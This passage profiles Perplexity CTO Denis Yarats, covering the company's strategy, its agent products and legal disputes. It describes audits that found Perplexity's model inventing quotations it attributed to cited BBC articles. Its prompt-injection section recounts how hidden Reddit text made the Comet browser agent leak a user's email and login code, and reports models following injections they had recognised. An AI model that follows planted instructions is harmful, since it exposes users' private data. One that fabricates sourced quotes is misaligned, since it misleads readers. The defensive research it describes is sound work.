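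He also argues that the base model is not a moat, or lasting protection against competitors. "Data is the moat", he says, together with the product and the brand. Many companies can buy or download a model that has already been through pre-training, the expensive first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Adapting the model to a particular product is harder, in his view, because it requires records of what users ask and which answers they prefer. Perplexity could show different versions to different users, measure the results and train whichever model was available on what it learned. Unexpectedly, many people looked up themselves or someone they were about to meet, and academics asked for PDFs and specialised literature.

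Perplexity depended on OpenAI, and in early 2023 Microsoft, which already had a search engine, a language model and a huge audience, released a very similar product in Bing. Yarats recalled thinking, "There is no good reason for why we should exist". But he said people preferred Perplexity "for whatever reason".

Starting as a wrapper has a strong case behind it, because it let a handful of people test demand within days. The argument that data would protect Perplexity from competitors is weaker, since Google and Microsoft have far more search data and any advantage from it should favour them. Yarats's best response is that Perplexity doesn't need the whole market. It targeted knowledge workers, whose searches lead to decisions and who can pay for a subscription, and he said in 2024 that matching Google's size was not the goal. He also conceded that Perplexity couldn't match Google's distribution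 on its own, which is why it made deals with small hardware companies such as Rabbit.

Perplexity's dependence on OpenAI became less of a problem than it had looked. Yarats said OpenAI's prices had fallen four- or fivefold in a year and that Perplexity needed OpenAI's models less as it built more in-house. But the in-house models that Hill and Segal describe all started from models other companies had pre-trained. Sonar, for example, which Perplexity released in February 2025, was built on Meta's Llama 3.3. By then OpenAI had also become a competitor, with its own search product.

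### Do the citations hold up?

NYU's profile repeats the company's position that clickable references limit the risk of hallucination. Fetching pages may lead the model to make fewer mistakes, or the links may help readers catch the mistakes it makes. The main audits did not test the first possibility, which would require running the same model with and without search. They are more informative about the second, because they checked whether the links led to the right pages and supported the answers.

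Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify articles from excerpts (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025, *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*; Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, making 200 queries per tool. Perplexity's free version answered 37% incorrectly, compared with more than 60% for the eight tools combined and 94% for xAI's Grok 3.

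The task was easy for a traditional search engine, since the researchers had picked excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. It was also unlike most people's searches, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had blocked Perplexity's crawler, so declining to answer was sometimes the right response. The paid version, Perplexity Pro, gave more correct answers than the free one but also more wrong ones, because it declined less often. Perplexity did not reply to the researchers.

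A larger study, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested full answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. The table gives the share of answers with significant problems. The last two columns are calculated from the counts in the report's appendix, and the quotation column covers only answers that contained direct quotes.

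| Assistant | Answers rated | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |

Perplexity had the best overall result, but 44% of its answers had sourcing problems, including minor ones. Gemini had by far the worst sourcing, often giving no direct link at all, yet it had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Good citations and accurate answers did not go together in this sample, though four products are too few to show whether that is true in general.

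The broadcasters had a stake in the findings because they were judging how AI companies treated their own journalism. They had also asked the assistants to use their material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The News International reported in *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* that Reuters asked the companies for comment.

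The BBC added a question about Birmingham's bin men. Perplexity's answer contained three quotations with links to BBC articles. Two of them, attributed to the Unite union and the city council, were not in the cited articles, and the BBC could not find them anywhere else. The third changed the union leader's words from "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". Perplexity had evidently retrieved relevant pages, but the model still made things up when it wrote the answer. Readers could have discovered this only by opening the links.

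The study also casts doubt on how well refusal training works. The four assistants together refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including the extra ones. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. Yarats had said the company trained its model to avoid this kind of unsupported answer, though the model had probably changed in the year since he spoke.

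Other audits checked citations statement by statement. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of only 40% to 68% across three answer engines, including Perplexity. In September 2026, according to The AI Downside, a group called Haus Research asked 310 factual questions about 210 technology companies and checked 1,826 citations that Perplexity's models attached to figures. For 34.7% of the citations, the page would not open or contained none of the figures cited. Because many claims had more than one citation, only 14.4% of claims had no working support. The second figure is the fairer measure of whether a reader willing to check every citation could verify an answer. Haus used Sonar models through the developer interface, so the consumer product may do better or worse.

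An accurate citation can still point to an unreliable page. Some of Perplexity's answers in the broadcasters' study treated satire as fact. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how sites get into AI answers, describes a 2026 comparison in which some GPT configurations cited more misinformation sources than Perplexity. But *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026), by the little-known research outfit Trellner Research, found that people were writing pages specifically for answer engines to cite. Trellner asked two Sonar models for the best products in 380 software categories and collected 7,534 citations. Nearly 60% pointed to sites outside the 100,000 most popular, partly because some categories were obscure, such as software for managing museum collections. However, several of the most-cited sites were built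 for AI models to read, and three that seemed to share an owner had published 215,128 machine-generated pages recommending software.

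## Chief technology officer in the period of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Perplexity began offering software that acts on what it reads by clicking, filling in forms and running programs for the user. A page written to fool this software could cause a wrong action as well as a bad answer, which a reader can check or ignore. Yarats oversaw the work on this software as chief technology officer. *Denis Yarats*, HumanX's speaker page for its April 2026 conference in San Francisco, gives him that title, and a research paper from October 2026 still lists him at Perplexity.

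Nasha Niva's *Startup with Belarusian roots developed an AI tool for programming* reports that Perplexity had over 100 million monthly users in mid-2026, about ten times as many as in April 2024. According to Open Source For You's *Perplexity Enters Open Source AI Agent Race With New Multi-Model Platform*, the company's annualised revenue rose from 100 million dollars in March 2025 to 500 million in April 2026.

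### From answers to actions

Perplexity's move to AI agents began with search. In February 2025 it launched Deep Research, which runs a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report. Yarats called it "agentic search" on X and said the team had worked on its speed and quality so that everyone could use it. People without a subscription got five reports a day.

Ten days later the company announced Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. Yarats described it as one of the most exciting projects he had been working on and invited engineers to apply. Comet came out that July. Its assistant can read the page a user has open and carry out tasks there, such as comparing products or drafting an email. Unlike an answer engine, which can use only what its crawler has fetched, a browser agent can also use pages behind a login through the user's accounts. That access provides most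 of Comet's usefulness, but it also led to security problems and Perplexity's dispute with Amazon.

Perplexity Computer followed on 25 February 2026. A user describes a project, and Computer divides it among smaller agents to produce a finished product, such as a website or a financial analysis. Trend Hunter's *Multi-Model Research Agents* reports that it drew on 19 AI models and was at first available only to subscribers paying 200 dollars a month. Yarats called it "the most exciting project to work on" and said it combined systems the company had built over several years, including its search engine, a "browsing cloud" and a "memory engine".

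Computer extends an idea Yarats held in 2024, that the company's core competence was directing each query to a suitable model. Srinivas now makes the same case for whole projects, telling Open Source For You that models are starting to specialise and that "there is value in being a master orchestrator". The argument is stronger for projects than for single questions because one project may need code, pictures and legal research, though it would weaken if one company's model became the best at all of them.

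In *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, Goldman (2026) linked the launch to the excitement over OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. In March, at its first developer conference, Ask 2026, Perplexity released a closer equivalent called Personal Computer, which runs on a Mac mini and can open the owner's files and apps. MediaPost reported that the company claimed Personal Computer was more secure than OpenClaw because the user has to confirm actions. It also logs its actions and has a kill switch, according to *Perplexity Computer hits desktop, mobile, Pro*.

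At the same conference, Yarats also said Perplexity was moving away from the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, and towards ordinary programming interfaces and command-line tools, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Perplexity Ditches MCP* (2026). The post gives trouble logging in to services and "context window bloat" as the reasons. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and descriptions of dozens of tools can use up much of that limit before work starts. An agent using command-line tools can instead look up a tool's instructions when it needs them.

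Yarats also said that Computer was built by "a small group of people and a lot of AI coding agents". He has a financial interest in such tools. Data Council's *Denis Yarats* lists him as a personal investor in Cursor and in Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Perplexity later built its own tool, Teammate. Its engineers have used it since May 2026 to find bugs and monitor services, Nasha Niva reports, and it would compete with Cursor if the company sold it.

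### Research under Yarats

Two people in senior technical posts at Perplexity had written papers with Yarats years earlier. Jerry Ma, his co-author on quasi-hyperbolic momentum, was deputy chief technology officer and vice president for global affairs when he gave the talk *The Computer, Reinvented* (Ma, 2026) at a United Nations agency in Geneva. In 2019, the two had also studied why a popular training method starts with small steps and gradually enlarges them. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the 2021 paper on model-based reinforcement learning, joined as research lead in August 2026, reporting to Yarats. Wilson is a professor at NYU whose work ranges from neural networks to Bayesian methods, which are ways of reasoning with probabilities (NYU, *Andrew Gordon Wilson*).

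Perplexity still researches reinforcement learning. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026), by two Perplexity researchers and one from NVIDIA, addresses a problem that the negotiating bots of 2017 also had. The reward comes only at the end, so a program learns little about which of its many steps helped.

Their method uses one language model as both student and teacher. The teacher gets extra information, such as a checked solution, and scores each word the student writes by how much more or less likely the teacher would have been to write it. This gives the student feedback at each step, but a teacher that has the answer may favour shortcuts the student can't take, and copying them would train the student to guess.

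Ardywibowo and colleagues therefore asked which teacher would push the student in the same direction as the reward does. One that qualifies chooses word $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_T(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_S(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student's own probability, $A$ is how much better than average the student does after that word, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the student is equally likely to take either of two steps, and one raises its expected score by 0.2 while the other lowers it by 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the teacher chooses the better step 88% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, it does so only 60% of the time and stays closer to the student.

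The exact advantages are usually unknown, so the teacher learns from its own rewards, with a penalty for diverging from the student. On a set of mathematics problems, the method matched GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, while generating a thirteenth as much text. A version that also rewarded the student directly beat GRPO by 4.2 percentage points on those problems and by 9.9 points on tasks that involve using apps. The theoretical result applies to an ideal teacher and a fixed student, but the researchers trained the two together, so the evidence for the method comes from these experiments. Yarats and Wilson are not among the paper's authors.

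### Instructions hidden in web pages

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from those in the page. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a comment, an advertisement or a shared document. An answer engine that follows the planted instructions writes something false or slanted. A browser agent that follows them may send a message, change a setting or disclose private data, because websites treat it as the user.

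Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated the danger in August 2025. Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the hidden instructions and gave away the user's email address and a one-time login code from their inbox. Brave said this happened because Comet passed the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave and fixed the flaw, but Brave reported after further tests that the fix was incomplete. Brave had a commercial interest in the finding, but its demonstration was specific enough for others to check.

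The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of what developers disclose about their agents, found no documented safety evaluation results for Comet. Perplexity may have run tests it did not publish.

Perplexity published research on the attacks. It first released BrowseSafe, a set of 14,719 web pages for testing whether a program can detect injections. In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues enlarged it to 38,675 pairs of pages in *BrowseSafe++*. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. Yarats is eighth of the nine authors on *BrowseSafe++*, which does not show what he contributed.

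The injections in 32,187 of the pairs came from live websites. The researchers started with pages that a working browser agent, presumably Comet, had read between September 2025 and September 2026. An automatic classifier and a list of suspicious phrases picked out about 1.1 million different pages. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the team kept the 58,036 pages where at least four of the six votes found an injection. The classifier alone had flagged about 603,000 pages, so at most about a tenth of those passed the vote. Because the pages came from real use, the team replaced names, brands and other identifying details with invented ones but left the injections unchanged. Further checks reduced the set to the final 32,187.

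The clean copies address a weakness in earlier tests. If the attacked pages came mostly from forums and the harmless ones from newspapers, a detector could score well just by recognising forums. Chen and colleagues trained a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to classify each page and to give the attacked copy a higher score than the clean one. The detector has 0.8 billion parameters and is based on Qwen3.5, an openly available Chinese model.

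They compared it with larger models given only a written instruction to look for injections. Each model saw the pages as HTML (a page's code), as Markdown (text with simple formatting) and as an accessibility tree (the outline browsers supply to screen readers). The table gives the approximate share of injections each model caught, calculated from its accuracy and false alarms, followed by the share of clean pages it wrongly flagged.

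| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% / 25.3% | 98% / 21.0% | 99% / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 78% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard had the highest overall accuracy in every format, from 93.1% to 98.3%, compared with about 91% for GPT-6 Astra. Its advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. GPT-6 Astra caught more attacks in two of the three formats. Claude Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms than BrowseSafe-Guard in those two formats, but missed more than a fifth of the injections. The small detector also cost far less, about 18 cents per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

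False alarms matter more in everyday browsing than in this test, where half the pages contained an attack. If one page in a thousand contained an attack, then out of 100,000 pages in HTML form, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,350 harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra would catch about 97 and wrongly flag about 14,300. A browser that stopped the agent at each alarm would be hard to use with either detector, and much harder with GPT-6 Astra.

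The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection and the other models were not. The whole test may also be too easy because of how the team collected the pages. It left out attacks that got past both the classifier and the phrase list, as well as those that failed the vote, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models detect the injections that are hardest to notice.

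Chen and colleagues also had fifteen of the models carry out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when asked to look for one. A high percentage is to be expected, since many of the models flag nearly all injections, including most of those they follow. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 both recognised and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5, although the two were about equally good at spotting attacks. A model that can recognise injections evidently may still follow one while working on another task, which is a reason to have a separate detector check each page before the agent reads it.

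The original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks, but attackers who could revise them succeeded on 31% to 95% of tasks, depending on the model.

These experiments only partly address the Agent Index. They evaluate a detector and models from several companies in a test environment, but do not measure how often attacks succeed against Comet itself with all its protections in place.

### Crawling, shopping and copyright

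Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Comet agent's shopping on Amazon with customers' accounts. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user should have the same permissions as the user. Amazon said that it could decide which automated programs entered its store and that Comet had not identified itself as one. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to stop accessing password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy any copies of Amazon's data. Perplexity was appealing the order that month, MediaPost reported.

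Many websites publish a file listing pages that automated programs should not visit, and some also block those programs. WSN reported in October 2025 that separate investigations by Wired and the internet company Cloudflare had found that Perplexity's crawlers got around these protections. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is not crawling. The distinction is reasonable for a single page, but the publisher still loses a visit if the user reads only the summary.

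The New York Times, the BBC and other news organisations have accused Perplexity of copyright infringement, and the New York Times sued in December 2025. Perplexity has introduced a scheme to share revenue with partners such as Time and the Los Angeles Times.

Yarats is a founder of Perplexity and the senior executive responsible for its technology, so his views on crawling are relevant. However, WSN's article does not connect him personally with any of the company's disputed decisions, and none of the answers it printed addresses them.

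### Statements on AI risk and policy

In interviews Yarats talks mainly about products, competition and research. He told WSN that Google was "the ultimate target" and that a smaller company could try things faster because it did not have the same constraints. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks from AI or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He also does not seem to have taken a public position on regulation. His warning that "every day can be the last day" was about complacency at Perplexity, which then had just over 300 employees.

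In April 2026 HumanX scheduled Yarats for a session called "AI is a 5 Layer Cake". According to the programme, the session would cover how the five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) fit together and drive the construction of new infrastructure.

Yarats comes closest to a public position on safety in BrowseSafe++, a paper he co-authored with eight others. BrowseSafe++ acknowledges in its ethics statement that people could misuse a collection of real attacks, but argues that researchers need real examples to build defences. It also recommends judging a defence by its false alarms and by what agents do during tasks, as well as by the attacks it detects. These points concern attackers who misuse an agent, rather than an agent that develops harmful aims of its own.

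He has said little about jobs beyond his remark about building Computer with few people and many coding agents. He offered the remark as praise for the project and did not discuss what it might mean for programmers. He was still recruiting at about the same stage of the company's growth, and he told WSN that New York, where Perplexity had a new office in Union Square, was an ideal place to find strong engineers.

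Yarats has supported open models more by using them than by arguing for them. Perplexity adapted openly available models for its answer engine and again for BrowseSafe-Guard, and in 2024 he described base models as parts that a company could replace. That is a commercial reason for using them, and it does not show whether he thinks developers should release the most capable models for anyone to download.
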